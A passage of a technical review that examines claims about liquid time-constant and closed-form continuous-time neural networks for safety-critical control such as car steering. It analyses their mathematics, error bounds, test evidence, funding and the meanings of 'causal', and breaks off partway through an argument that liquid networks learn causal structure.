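# Continuous-time neural networks in safety-critical control: the claims made for them and the evidence so far

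## What continuous-time networks are and what is claimed for them

A continuous-time neural network is one whose internal state has a value at every moment. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Most networks that process sequences update their state once per input and don't define it between inputs. A continuous-time network describes how the state changes over time, using either a differential equation or a formula that includes elapsed time. Researchers have used such networks to steer cars, fly drones and predict deaths in intensive care. Their developers present them as a way to build machine learning systems that people can trust where errors cause injuries.

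### A camera that steers a car

A controller sets a machine's inputs so that the machine behaves as its designers want, and a feedback controller does this by measuring the results of its own actions. In a car that uses a camera to keep to its lane, a network turns each picture into a steering command, the car moves, and the next picture shows the road from a slightly different place. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, trained networks for this task on video at 30 frames a second and tested them in a Lexus at a steady 30 km/h, which is about 28 centimetres of travel between frames. Each network had a convolutional head, a set of image-processing layers that turns pixels into a short list of features, and a smaller controller that turns the features into steering.

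If the car drifts left, the road appears further to the right in the next camera image, and a good controller steers back. A wrong command also changes the next image, so the same feedback can make an error worse.

Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure could endanger human life, cause heavy economic loss or extensively damage the environment. Pacemakers, aircraft flight controls and cars that steer themselves among people all qualify. Such systems can be hard to check, as Knight shows with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software was allowed at most one failure in 10,000 demands. It passed 48% of its tests, and for many of the others the testers could not work out whether it had passed. A steering network is similarly hard to check, since nobody can write down the correct command for every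 picture a camera might take.

### Recurrent networks and the gaps between observations

A single picture shows where the road is, but not how the view has been changing. A recurrent network keeps some information about the past in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with each input. The new state hᵢ depends on the old state hᵢ₋₁ and the new observation xᵢ, written hᵢ = RNNCell(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ). The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds gates that control what enters the memory, what stays and what leaves. Experiments on continuous-time networks often compare them with LSTMs.

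The formula does not include the time between observations. This hardly matters when inputs arrive at a steady rate, but it matters a great deal in a hospital, where a nurse may take a patient's blood pressure every hour and a laboratory may test the blood once a day. *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud, 2019) describes the usual workarounds. An engineer can divide the timeline into equal intervals and average the observations in each, but this discards information about timing, which is often useful because doctors order more tests for sicker patients. Giving the network the length of each gap as an extra input still leaves the state between observations undefined. A third workaround lets the state decay towards zero during a gap, but Mozer and colleagues found in 2017 that this did not improve predictions.

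### Differential equations, solvers and neural ODEs

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes. Zimmering and Niggemann (2024), in *Integrating Continuous-Time Neural Networks in Engineering*, introduce the idea with a weight on a spring and a damper:

m·y″ + b·y′ + k·y = f

Here y is the weight's displacement, y′ its speed and y″ its acceleration; m is the mass, b the damping, k the stiffness of the spring and f any outside force. The current position, speed and force determine the current acceleration. Finding where the weight will be a second from now means adding up all the small changes along the way.

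A numerical solver adds up the changes over time. The simplest one, Euler's method, multiplies the current rate by a short time step, adds the result to the current value and repeats. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate per second equal to its size. After one second its true value is about 0.368. Euler's method gives 0.25 with two steps of half a second and 0.349 with ten steps of a tenth of a second. Smaller steps improve accuracy but take more computing time, so modern solvers estimate their error and adjust the step size as they go.

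Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, put a neural network where the physicist would put a law of nature:

dh/dt = f(h, t, θ)

The network f, with parameters θ, computes only the rate of change of the state h, and a solver computes the state itself. This design is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. The idea came from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, as an Euler step does. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a neural ODE with 220,000 parameters misclassified 0.42% of the images, and a residual network with 600,000 misclassified 0.41%. A user can also loosen the solver's tolerance after training to save time on a small computer. That changes the network's outputs, so a safety engineer would also have to check the solver's settings if the network were used in a car.

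Continuous-time networks have their clearest advantage when observations arrive at irregular intervals. Rubanova and colleagues proposed the ODE-RNN, in which a solver carries the network's state across the gap between observations, however long, and an ordinary recurrent update then takes in the new observation. The ODE-RNN took 60% longer to run than a standard gated recurrent network, which is similar to an LSTM.

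The argument from timing is weaker for steering. Rubanova and colleagues themselves consider standard recurrent networks good enough for regularly spaced data with few missing values, which is roughly what a camera at 30 frames a second supplies. The case for continuous time in a car must therefore rest on something else, such as the form of the particular equation. In a 2021 talk with Daniela Rus, *Liquid Neural Networks*, Ramin Hasani, first author of the 2022 paper, conceded that plain neural ODEs were "even worse than a simple long short-term memory network" (LSTM) in real-world use. Zimmering and Niggemann found that LSTMs and their relatives still dominated learning from machines and industrial plant, and that engineers often avoid the kind of numerical solvers neural ODEs use because they need so much computation.

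### Learning from a driver and testing the result

The steering networks learn by imitation, with training that adjusts them until they reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Hasani and colleagues used three hours of video and steering data from a human driver on rural roads in different weather and seasons. They added artificial views from a car pointing the wrong way and the corrections that would bring it back on course.

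They had good reason to add them, because a careful driver seldom strays and the recordings therefore contain few examples of recovery. A network that makes one small mistake soon receives images unlike any in its training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) cites a result by Ross and Bagnell: if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps acting on its own. Ten seconds of driving at 30 commands a second is 300 steps. With one error in 10,000, a learner that stayed on the expert's path would expect 0.03 mistakes, while the worst case is nine. Training the learner on situations that its own actions produce makes the worst case grow with T rather than T². Imitation is still the dominant way to train networks that drive from camera to command, according to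 the August survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which a network is trained and those in which it is used. Examples include snow on a road that the network was trained on only in summer, and electrical noise in the camera. The controller's own mistakes also cause a shift, but only when the controller is driving.

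In an open-loop test, the network predicts on recorded data, and its outputs have no effect on the next input. In a closed-loop test, the network steers a real or simulated vehicle, so its outputs affect what it receives next. Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, recovery or interaction with other road users, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Choosing better test data and a better error measure made the test results match driving performance considerably more closely. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still treats it as unclear whether current offline tests reflect performance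 on the road.

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020), a paper on continuous-time networks, compared several steering networks. An LSTM did best in the open-loop test but failed to drive properly once the researchers disturbed its input. Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses, because simulated roads differ from real ones and testing on real roads is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

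### From a theorem of 1993 to the closed-form networks of 2022

Continuous-time networks are much older than the neural ODE. Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura published the central early theorem in 1993, and an earlier text of it survives in conference proceedings. There Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, describe a recurrent network of m units by

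duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ/τᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼσ(uⱼ) + Iᵢ

The first term pulls the state u of unit i back towards zero at a rate set by the time constant τ. The second term adds signals from all the units, weighted by the connections w and squashed by the function σ, and I is the external input. Funahashi and Nakamura proved that such a network, with enough units and a suitable starting state, can follow any smooth dynamical system over a finite time to any desired accuracy.

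The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but does not guarantee that training on a limited set of examples will find it. The proof also leaves out external inputs, which a steering network needs. *Time-Uniform Universal Approximation and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bishop, 2025) has since extended this kind of result to random inputs and unlimited time, but it is still a result about approximation.

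The neural ODE of 2018 let a network set the rate of change of its hidden state. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) returned to equations with a time constant and made each neuron's speed of response depend on its input, an idea taken loosely from the nerve cells of small animals. The same year, Lechner and colleagues wired these liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons into a sparse, four-layer controller modelled loosely on a worm's nervous system. This neural circuit policy (NCP) steered a car with 19 neurons and 253 connections, not counting the convolutional head. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), published in 2022, is based on an approximate solution of the LTC equation, so it needs no numerical solver. Hasani and colleagues reported that it was between one and five orders of magnitude faster than solver-based networks.

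### The claim of November 2022

MIT announced the CfC in *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models* (2022), released the day the CfC paper appeared. Rus, the paper's senior author and director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, called the models "causal, compact, explainable, and efficient to train and predict" and said they "open the way to trustworthy machine learning for safety-critical applications". Much of this repeated the 2021 talk, in which Rus had described the aim as models "much more compact" and "much more explainable" than deep networks, and Hasani had said that liquid networks capture the true causal structure of their data.

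The announcement also quoted Sildomar Monteiro, who led the AI and machine learning group at Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, and had no part in the paper. Monteiro praised a significant improvement in computing efficiency and saw "the potential to enable" more applications in safety-critical commercial and defence systems. These networks had needed too much computation for practical use, and now they needed less. His claim is much narrower than Rus's, and his quoted remarks do not mention causality or explanation.

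The paper is also more cautious than the announcement. In discussing limitations, Hasani and colleagues speculate that it may be easier to infer causality from the older, slower networks in differential-equation form than from the closed form. They leave open which form is easier to verify mathematically. Both questions matter in deciding whether to trust a network.

"Trustworthy" covers too much to test in one go. It has to be split into properties that can succeed or fail separately:

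| Property | Meaning for a controller | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Commands depend on what ought to determine them, such as the course of the road | Change one feature of the scene and see whether the command changes as it should |
| Compact | The controller has few neurons and parameters and needs little computing | Count every part, image layers included, and time it on the intended hardware |
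| Explainable | An inspector can work out why the network gave a command | Check whether the explanation predicts what the network does next |
| Robust | Performance holds up under distribution shift | Run closed-loop tests in new seasons, in new places and with noise |
| Provably safe | A proof rules out unsafe states under stated assumptions | Check the proof, and whether the assumptions hold in the real machine |
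| Assured | A structured argument with evidence covers a stated use | Have independent assessors review it against a safety standard |

A controller with only 19 neurons can still steer a car off the road. Even if an inspector fully understands why a network followed the edge of the road in summer, the network may lose that edge under snow. A proof that a neuron's activity stays bounded also doesn't guarantee that the car will stay in its lane.

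### Who did the research and who paid for it

Much of the favourable evidence comes from one overlapping group. Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Rus co-wrote the LTC, NCP and CfC papers and later founded a company together. Radu Grosu of TU Wien, who supervised Hasani's doctorate with Rus, co-wrote the first two. The group worked mainly at MIT, TU Wien and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria), and the CfC paper had further authors from Aalborg and Vienna. The papers also build on one another. The 2022 CfC team used recordings from a car steered by a trained NCP to check the closed-form approximation. Agreement among the three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate laboratories would be.

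Boeing partly supported Hasani and Rus in all three papers. The Austrian Science Fund also supported all three, as did the US National Science Foundation through Amini's fellowship. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme contributed to the LTC and NCP papers, the Austrian Research Promotion Agency to the NCP paper, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory to the NCP and CfC papers. The CfC paper also acknowledges MIT, the US Office of Naval Research and the Poul Due Jensen Foundation.

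The NCP and CfC papers declare no competing interests, and funding from an aircraft maker does not make an experiment wrong. But Monteiro, the one outside expert in MIT's announcement, worked for a subsidiary of a company that had helped to fund the research, so the comment deserves less weight than an independent expert's would. The researchers published their code under an open licence, so other laboratories can repeat much of the work without their help.

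## How liquid and closed-form networks compute

The liquid time-constant network (LTC) and the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) both start from the same equation for a single neuron. The equation can be solved by hand when the input is steady, so it is fairly easy to check how much of the LTC's mathematics carries over to the CfC. This check affects how far the CfC can be trusted, because its developers justify it partly by its derivation from the LTC.

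### A neuron whose speed depends on its input

Hasani and colleagues took the LTC equation in 2020 from a simplified model of a nerve cell. The cell's voltage x leaks back towards zero at a rate w. Synapses, the junctions through which other cells act on it, add a current f·(A − x), which pulls x towards a target A and fades as x gets close. Adding the leak and the current gives

dx/dt = −w·x + f·(A − x) = −(w + f)·x + A·f

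In the artificial network, x is the state of one neuron, and training determines w and A. The target A is positive for a connection that excites the neuron and negative for one that inhibits it. The function f is a small neural network that takes the current input I and the states of the connected neurons. In the standard case, its output lies between 0 (a closed synapse) and 1 (a fully open one).

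The function f appears twice in the equation. In the term A·f, it pushes the state, as inputs do in the older network of Funahashi and Nakamura. In the term (w + f)·x, it changes how fast the neuron responds. A neuron's time constant is the time it needs, under a steady input, to cover about 63% of the distance to its resting value. Here the time constant equals 1/(w + f). If w is 0.1 per second, the time constant is 10 seconds when f is 0 and about 0.9 seconds when f is 1. "Liquid" refers to this variation with the input.

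The resting value is A·f/(w + f), so it depends on the input too. With the same w and A = 1, the neuron settles at 0.5 when f is 0.1 and at 0.91 when f is 1. Because f controls both the speed and the resting value, a single synapse can't drive a neuron strongly and slowly at once.

### Why the state stays bounded

Suppose A is positive. When x is 0, the equation gives a rate of change of A·f, which is never negative. When x equals A, the rate is −w·A, which is negative. A state that starts between 0 and A therefore stays there, however large the input becomes. With several synapses, the range runs from the lowest to the highest of zero and all the targets. Hasani and colleagues proved this, and also that the time constant never rises above 1/w or falls below a floor set by the strength of the incoming connections. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*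 (2018) contains an early form of both bounds. *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control* (2024) gives a similar guarantee for a later variant for groups of robots. Each state stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there and the parameters meet certain conditions.

The argument works only if f is positive. The LTC paper also gives the hyperbolic tangent as a possible choice for f, but that function runs from −1 to 1, so the guarantee can fail. If w is 0.5 and f is −0.8, then w + f is negative and the state moves away from its equilibrium faster and faster. An engineer relying on the bound has to check which function the network uses.

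The numerical solver must respect the bound as well. The LTC equation is stiff, meaning that fast and slow changes occur together and standard solvers need very small steps. Hasani and colleagues designed a "fused" solver for it, with the update

new x = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(w + f))

where Δt is the length of the step. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old state, the target A and zero, so the new state stays in range at any step size. A plain Euler step can overshoot.

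An LTC's state is bounded, unlike that of a plain neural ODE, whose network can push the state in any direction without limit. An LSTM's output is also bounded, lying between −1 and 1 by construction.

### The wiring of a neural circuit policy

The LTC equation does not specify which neurons connect to which. A neural circuit policy (NCP) connects them in four layers. Sensory neurons receive features from the convolutional head and pass signals to interneurons, which combine them and send the result to command neurons. The command neurons connect to one another, so signals can circulate among them, and to the motor neurons, which produce the output.

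Most of the possible connections between neurons are missing. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) relates this pattern to the nematode *C. elegans*, in which a neuron receives signals from about 12 to 15 others. The driving network has 253 connections among 19 neurons, or about 13 per neuron.

A network's wiring can be chosen separately from its neuron equation. Farsang and Grosu connect 19 liquid neurons all to all. *Liquid Fourier Latent Dynamics Networks for fast GPU-based numerical simulations* (2024), a paper on simulating the heart, uses closed-form neurons in NCP wiring, where each layer's output is the next layer's input. The bound on the LTC state holds for any wiring because it depends only on each neuron's equation.

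### From the equation to a closed form

A closed form is a formula that gives the state at time t without stepping through earlier times. Hasani and colleagues derived one in 2022 for the smallest possible case, a single neuron with one input and no connection to itself, so f depends only on the input I.

The first step changes the equation. They added a constant term w·A to the right-hand side, which turns A·f into A·(w + f) and lets the whole expression factor:

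dx/dt = (w + f)·(A − x)

Now the distance between x and A simply shrinks at the rate w + f. Starting from x(0), the solution is

x(t) = A + (x(0) − A) · e^(−wt) · P

where P = e^(−∫f), and the integral adds up f(I) over the whole time from 0 to t.

That integral is the remaining obstacle, because the input can be any signal. If the input stays constant between observations, the integral becomes a running sum of f times the length of each interval. The 2022 paper includes this exact result but points out that a fast-changing signal may need very many intervals. It therefore replaces P with a quantity that uses only the input at the present moment:

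Q = e^(−f(I)·t) · f(−I)

The result is the paper's central closed-form expression, x(t) ≈ A + (x(0) − A)·e^(−wt)·Q. It depends on earlier inputs only through x(0).

### What the error bound says

The paper's abstract calls the approximation "tightly bounded". The bound is

error ≤ |x(0) − A| · e^(−wt)

and its proof takes two lines. The exact solution and the approximation differ only in that one has P where the other has Q, so the error is |x(0) − A|·e^(−wt)·|P − Q|. Both P and Q lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1.

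This argument doesn't depend on how Q was chosen, so any quantity between 0 and 1 would satisfy the same bound. The constant ½ would halve the guaranteed error, because it is never more than ½ away from P. "Tight" means that no smaller bound would be true for this formula. Hasani and colleagues show this with an input that stays very low and jumps just before time t. P is then close to 1 because f was almost zero nearly all the time, while Q depends only on the final value and is close to 0, so the full worst-case error can occur.

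A second restriction is that the bound limits only the distance between the closed form and the altered equation, the one that includes w·A, and not the distance between the closed form and the original LTC.

### One neuron by hand

A small calculation with w = 1, A = 1 and x(0) = 0 shows how large that distance can be. The input is held at the level where f(I) and f(−I) are both 0.5. These values simplify the arithmetic and do not come from a trained network.

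| Time | Original LTC | With the added term | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Long run | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

At t = 1, the error bound is 0.37. The closed form differs from the altered equation by 0.11, well within the bound, but it differs from the original LTC by 0.63. The difference from the original never disappears, because the original settles at A·f/(w + f), which is one third here, while the altered equation settles at A.

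Under a steady input, an LTC neuron settles at a level that depends on the input's strength. With the added term, it settles at A whatever the input, and the input affects only how quickly it gets there. The neuron therefore eventually loses information about the strength of a steady input.

The closed form is also wrong at the start, where it gives 0.5 for a state that is 0 by definition. Restarting the formula at each camera frame would compound this error, because each restart halves the distance to A before any time has passed. After ten frames at 30 frames a second, the neuron in the worked example would be at 0.999, while the altered equation gives 0.39 and the original LTC 0.13 for the same third of a second.

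With the fused solver, the original neuron reaches 0.20 at t = 1 if the solver takes one step and 0.25 if it takes ten. If the input is constant, the original equation has an exact solution with no added term. The state moves from x(0) toward A·f/(w + f), and the remaining distance shrinks as e^(−(w+f)t).

### The reply from the driving network

Hasani and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that the extra constant "may appear to profoundly alter the dynamics", but say that numerical experiments suggest the effect is marginal. In the earlier preprint, they explain that they added the term for symmetry but don't include this warning.

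The preprint's evidence for the closed form comes from the NCP that steered a car. The researchers put that network's trained parameters into the closed form, ran it on recorded test drives, and compared its output neuron with the original's. The mean squared error was 0.006, or a typical error of about 0.08 on the neuron's own scale. They call this a "sanity check", which seems fair, since it was an open-loop test of one output neuron of one network on recorded data. The published conversion procedure also takes the recorded activity of the original neurons as an input. If the test followed that procedure, an error in one neuron could not spread to the next.

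The equations suggest that the added term has little effect when the leak w is very weak. The term moves the resting value by a fraction w/(w + f) of A, which is two thirds in the worked neuron but only 2% if w is 0.01. However, the error bound shrinks as e^(−wt), so with w = 0.01 it takes 460 units of time to fall to 1% of its starting value, which makes it nearly useless. A larger w makes the bound shrink faster but also moves the resting value further.

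The 0.006 result makes it plausible that the closed form can follow a trained LTC under some conditions. It doesn't support MIT's statement in the 2022 announcement that putting the closed form into the driving network would give "the exact behavior".

### The CfC that people train

The CfC used in the experiments is even further removed from the LTC. Its designers generally used the closed form as a starting point for a new network and trained that network from scratch, rather than converting a trained LTC. An error in the approximation therefore does not make a CfC inaccurate, but it weakens any claim that the CfC must behave like an LTC.

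Hasani and colleagues began by replacing x(0) − A with a trained parameter B. This gives a formula in which the earlier state matters only as an input to f. The exponential then caused trouble in training. It falls to zero so quickly that the whole state collapses to A, and the error signal that should adjust the parameters vanishes with it. They replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which falls more gently. They also replaced the remaining constants with neural networks, g and h, and weighted the two so that their shares always add up to one:

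x(t) = σ(−f·t) · g + [1 − σ(−f·t)] · h

The functions f, g and h all take in the previous state and the current input, and they share their first layers, which the paper calls the backbone. The sigmoid acts as a gate that blends g and h. If f is 2 per second, g has a weight of 0.50 at t = 0, 0.12 after one second and 0.02 after two. If f is 0.2 per second, the weight takes ten seconds to reach 0.12. Because f depends on the input, so does the speed at which the network moves from g to h.

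Making h a network lets the long-run value depend on the input again, which restores the information lost in the altered equation. The value at t = 0 is still odd. Hasani and colleagues describe the sigmoid as approximately 1 there, but their printed formula gives ½, which produces an even mixture of g and h whatever the previous state was.

The researchers tested four versions of the network, and the results show how much each modification contributes. The first task was to recognise what a person was doing from smartphone sensor data, and the second was to predict the next state of a simulated walking robot. The third was to identify handwritten digits. For this task, the researchers turned each image into a string of black and white pixels and merged every run of equal pixels into one event with a duration.

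| Version | Difference | Activity, accuracy | Walker, squared error | Digits, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cf-S | Keeps the exponential and the constants | 87.0% | 0.948 | 95.2% |
| CfC-noGate | Gates g but adds h in full | 85.6% | 0.650 | 97.0% |
| CfC | The equation above | 84.9% | 0.643 | 95.4% |
| CfC-mmRNN | Puts a CfC inside a network with separate memory, such as an LSTM | 86.0% | 0.617 | 98.1% |

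On the walking robot, an LTC had an error of 0.662. Cf-S, the version closest to the derivation, did much worse than the LTC it approximates, while the versions with learned replacements did slightly better than the LTC. On the activity data, Cf-S did best. The derivation seems to have been a useful template, but at least on the robot, a good part of the performance probably came from the later changes.

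### What the CfC inherits

Few of the LTC's proofs carry over to the CfC. The bound on the LTC's state depends on the signs in its differential equation, and the CfC has no differential equation. A CfC's state always lies between g and h, so it is bounded if the designer ends both of those networks in a function with bounded output. The published architecture leaves the choice of networks open, so this bound depends on the implementation. The bound on the time constant also disappears unless the designer restricts f, because a negative f would make the gate move towards g over time instead of h.

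The LTC also has its own version of Funahashi and Nakamura's approximation theorem. Hasani and colleagues argue that the first closed-form network is equally general because it approximates the LTC's equation. This argument is much weaker than the one for the LTC, because a constant would also satisfy the bound on the approximation error. The network they finally recommend may well be as flexible, but that flexibility would come from the three neural networks it contains, which can be of any size.

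Under standard conditions, a differential equation can be run backwards to recover an earlier state from a later one. An acknowledged limitation of CfCs is that they do not guarantee this, because two different states may lead to the same result.

The other claims rest on experiments, including the claim that CfCs keep the LTC's robustness in driving. The prediction tests suggest that the two networks are related but behave differently. On the activity data, the LTC reached 88.2% in the 2020 paper and the CfC reached 84.9% in the 2022 paper, and both papers followed the set-up of Rubanova and colleagues. Razzaq and colleagues trained both networks under one fixed protocol. The CfC did better on the digits, with 96.1% against 93.0%, and on one forecasting task, with a squared error of 0.087 against 0.110. On a weather forecasting task, the LTC had the lower average error, 1.64 against 2.54,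 though results varied widely between runs.

### A gated network that knows the time

Apart from its origins, the CfC looks a lot like a gated recurrent network that receives elapsed time. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, computes its new state by blending the old state with a candidate, in proportions set by a gate. A CfC blends two candidates instead. *MTLiquid* (2026), a paper on health monitoring, describes elapsed time as simply another input to the CfC's gate.

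A CfC still differs from a GRU or LSTM in two ways. If an engineer appends the elapsed time to a GRU's inputs, the gate adds it to the other signals with a fixed weight. A CfC multiplies the elapsed time by f, so the effect of a gap depends on the network's recent inputs. This is the feature that CfCs most clearly retain from liquid networks. The second difference is an advantage of GRUs and LSTMs, which can hold a gate open and copy their memory forward unchanged. A CfC has no direct path for the old state and must learn to reproduce it through g or h. Hasani and colleagues warn that CfCs can suffer from vanishing gradients and recommend the version with a separate memory for sequences longer than a couple of hundred steps.

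The speed of an LSTM's memory also depends on its input. Razzaq and colleagues show that its forget gate, which sets how much of the old memory to keep, acts as an adjustable time constant of Δ/(1 − gate), where Δ is the time between steps. At 30 frames a second, a gate of 0.9 gives a time constant of a third of a second, and a gate of 0.99 gives 3.3 seconds. In their view, the LSTM and the LTC use the same mechanism, developed independently. The difference is that the LSTM treats Δ as constant.

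That assumption holds for a camera with a steady frame rate. If t is the same at every frame, f·t is f multiplied by a constant, which training could absorb into the parameters of f. The CfC can then compute only what an ordinary recurrent network with the same gate could, so any advantage in driving must come from how the gate and the candidates are arranged or from the wiring.

Two studies that compared the CfC with other networks on irregularly sampled digits got opposite results. Hasani and colleagues compared it with two gated networks that use elapsed time, the PhasedLSTM and the CT-GRU. The CfC scored 95.4%, against 86.8% for the PhasedLSTM and 87.5% for the CT-GRU. On Razzaq and colleagues' version of the task, the CfC scored 96.1%, the PhasedLSTM 98.7% and the CT-GRU 98.6%. They gave every network the same width, learning rate and number of training rounds and tuned none of them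 individually, but the total number of parameters still differed. Neither experiment settles which design is better, and the reversal is better evidence about the effect of training choices than about the equations.

### Later versions, and second thoughts about the derivation

Some researchers have kept the added term. Jiang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Liquid Gated Attention*, adopt it on the authority of the 2022 paper and solve the altered equation from one observation to the next. This gives

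new x = G · (old x) + (1 − G) · A

where G = e^(−wΔ − ∫f) and the integral now covers only the interval Δ since the last observation. When no time has passed G is 1 and the state does not change, so the false jump at the start is gone. They estimate the integral from the inputs at the two ends of the interval, which keeps some information about what happened in between. But the resting value is still A for any steady input, and the full network adds a normalisation step that departs from the LTC again. They describe the result as inspired by continuous time and not as an exact solver.

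Others have avoided the term. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) solves a closely related equation by treating its coefficients as constant over a short interval, which gives the kind of exact solution shown above for the original neuron. According to Razzaq and colleagues, Clotilde Cantini and colleagues restated the exact closed form of the LTC in 2025 and computed it with a recursive algorithm to any desired precision. The survey also lists a 2026 paper by Xingyu Liang and colleagues, *Rederived closed-form continuous-time neural networks*. Two groups' return to the derivation suggests that it could be improved, though neither title shows that it was wrong. Razzaq and colleagues also say that closed forms in general have errors that grow as the underlying dynamics become more nonlinear.

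The name "CfC" now refers to more than one equation. The survey gives a version in which the state starts from its previous value and approaches a learned target exponentially. This formula is correct at t = 0, but it lacks the sigmoid and the two competing networks of the 2022 version. Anyone who wants to verify a CfC needs to know which equation the software uses.

The other main line of development changes the neuron. In an electrical circuit, the time constant is the product of resistance and capacitance, and a larger capacitance makes the voltage respond more slowly to the same current. In an LTC, the synapses vary the resistance while the capacitance stays fixed. Mónika Farsang, Sophie Neubauer and Radu Grosu proposed liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance networks (LRCs) in 2024, in which the input and the state influence both resistance and capacitance. This weakens the link noted earlier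 between how fast a neuron's state changes and the value it moves toward. Razzaq and colleagues credit the change with better accuracy and better damping of oscillations.

Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, tested which parts of the design matter. They built versions with only a variable capacitance and versions with both variable parts. For each, they compared using one response curve per neuron with using a separate curve for every connection. All the networks had 19 fully connected neurons and learned lane-keeping from human driving. The researchers then tested them in a simulator in summer and winter scenes. The LRCs predicted the human's steering most accurately on held-out data. When a neuron could have a different curve for each connection, training produced different curves instead of converging on one.

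Farsang and Grosu write these networks as gated recurrent networks, with one term for what to forget and another for what to update. The forget gate is the liquid time constant of the underlying circuit.

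## Causal: three meanings and what has been shown for each

MIT's strongest claim about liquid networks came in 2021, when MIT News' *These neural networks know what they're doing* reported that they learn "the true cause-and-effect structure" of a navigation task. Hasani added that because they reason "in a causal way", people can see how they make decisions, which is "essential for safety-critical applications". The word "causal" has at least three meanings in this research, and a network can be causal in one sense but not the others.

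### Timing, interventions and reasons for acting

In signal processing, a system is causal if its output depends only on inputs that have already arrived. Any ordinary recurrent network, including LSTMs, ODE-RNNs, LTCs and CfCs, meets this condition because it computes its new state from the old state and the current observation. A bidirectional network does not, because it also processes a recording backwards from the end, so it could not steer a moving car. *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind MIT's announcement, attributes this "temporal causation" even to a plain neural ODE. Every controller needs this property to run, so it is no reason to trust one controller over another.

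In statistics, a causal model predicts what happens when someone intervenes. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. A structural causal model captures the difference by giving each variable an equation of its own:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ for influences from outside the model. Intervening on a variable, written do(X), means setting its value directly, which disconnects it from its usual causes. The other equations then give the consequences.

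The third meaning, which matters most for safety, applies to a controller that has learned by imitation. It is causal if it responds to what caused the expert's actions, not to things that merely accompanied them. MIT News gives the example of a network that keeps a car in its lane by using the bushes beside the road as a guide. That network will drive well only while there are bushes.

### A car that brakes because its brake light is on

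de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with two driving networks. One sees the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the recorded driving well. The first, however, has learned to brake when the light is on, so on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second has to look at the pedestrian, and drives well with less information.

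More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. They stop occurring together only when the network drives, because the light then depends on the network's own actions.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the network could see. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the other networks and still scored fewer points.

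They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove only about half as far and averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

These results are directly relevant to liquid networks, which also carry a memory of the past. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a "copycat problem", in which a network with access to past observations learns to repeat the previous action. At 30 frames a second, a human driver's steering hardly changes from one frame to the next, so a network that repeats the previous action has a small error on recordings. Nothing in the LTC equation prevents a network from learning to do this.

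De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy based on intervention. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes among n observed variables. They trained one network that could act on any of these sets, then found the right set either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the network act and scoring the result. On the two control tasks, letting the network act identified the true causes within tens of trials. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games, and they tested neither method on realistic driving.

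### The argument for liquid networks

Vorbach and colleagues argue that LTCs learn causes without any such help. Their argument has five steps:

1. A differential equation with a unique solution is a causal structure, because its present state determines its near future.
2. A plain neural ODE is still not a causal model. Its equation has no term for outside input, so it cannot represent an intervention from outside.
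3. Dynamic causal models, which neuroscientists use to study how brain regions influence one another, can represent interventions.
4. The LTC equation has the same essential terms as a dynamic causal model, so an LTC is one.
5. Training keeps this property. An LTC trained on demonstrations therefore learns the causal structure of the task.

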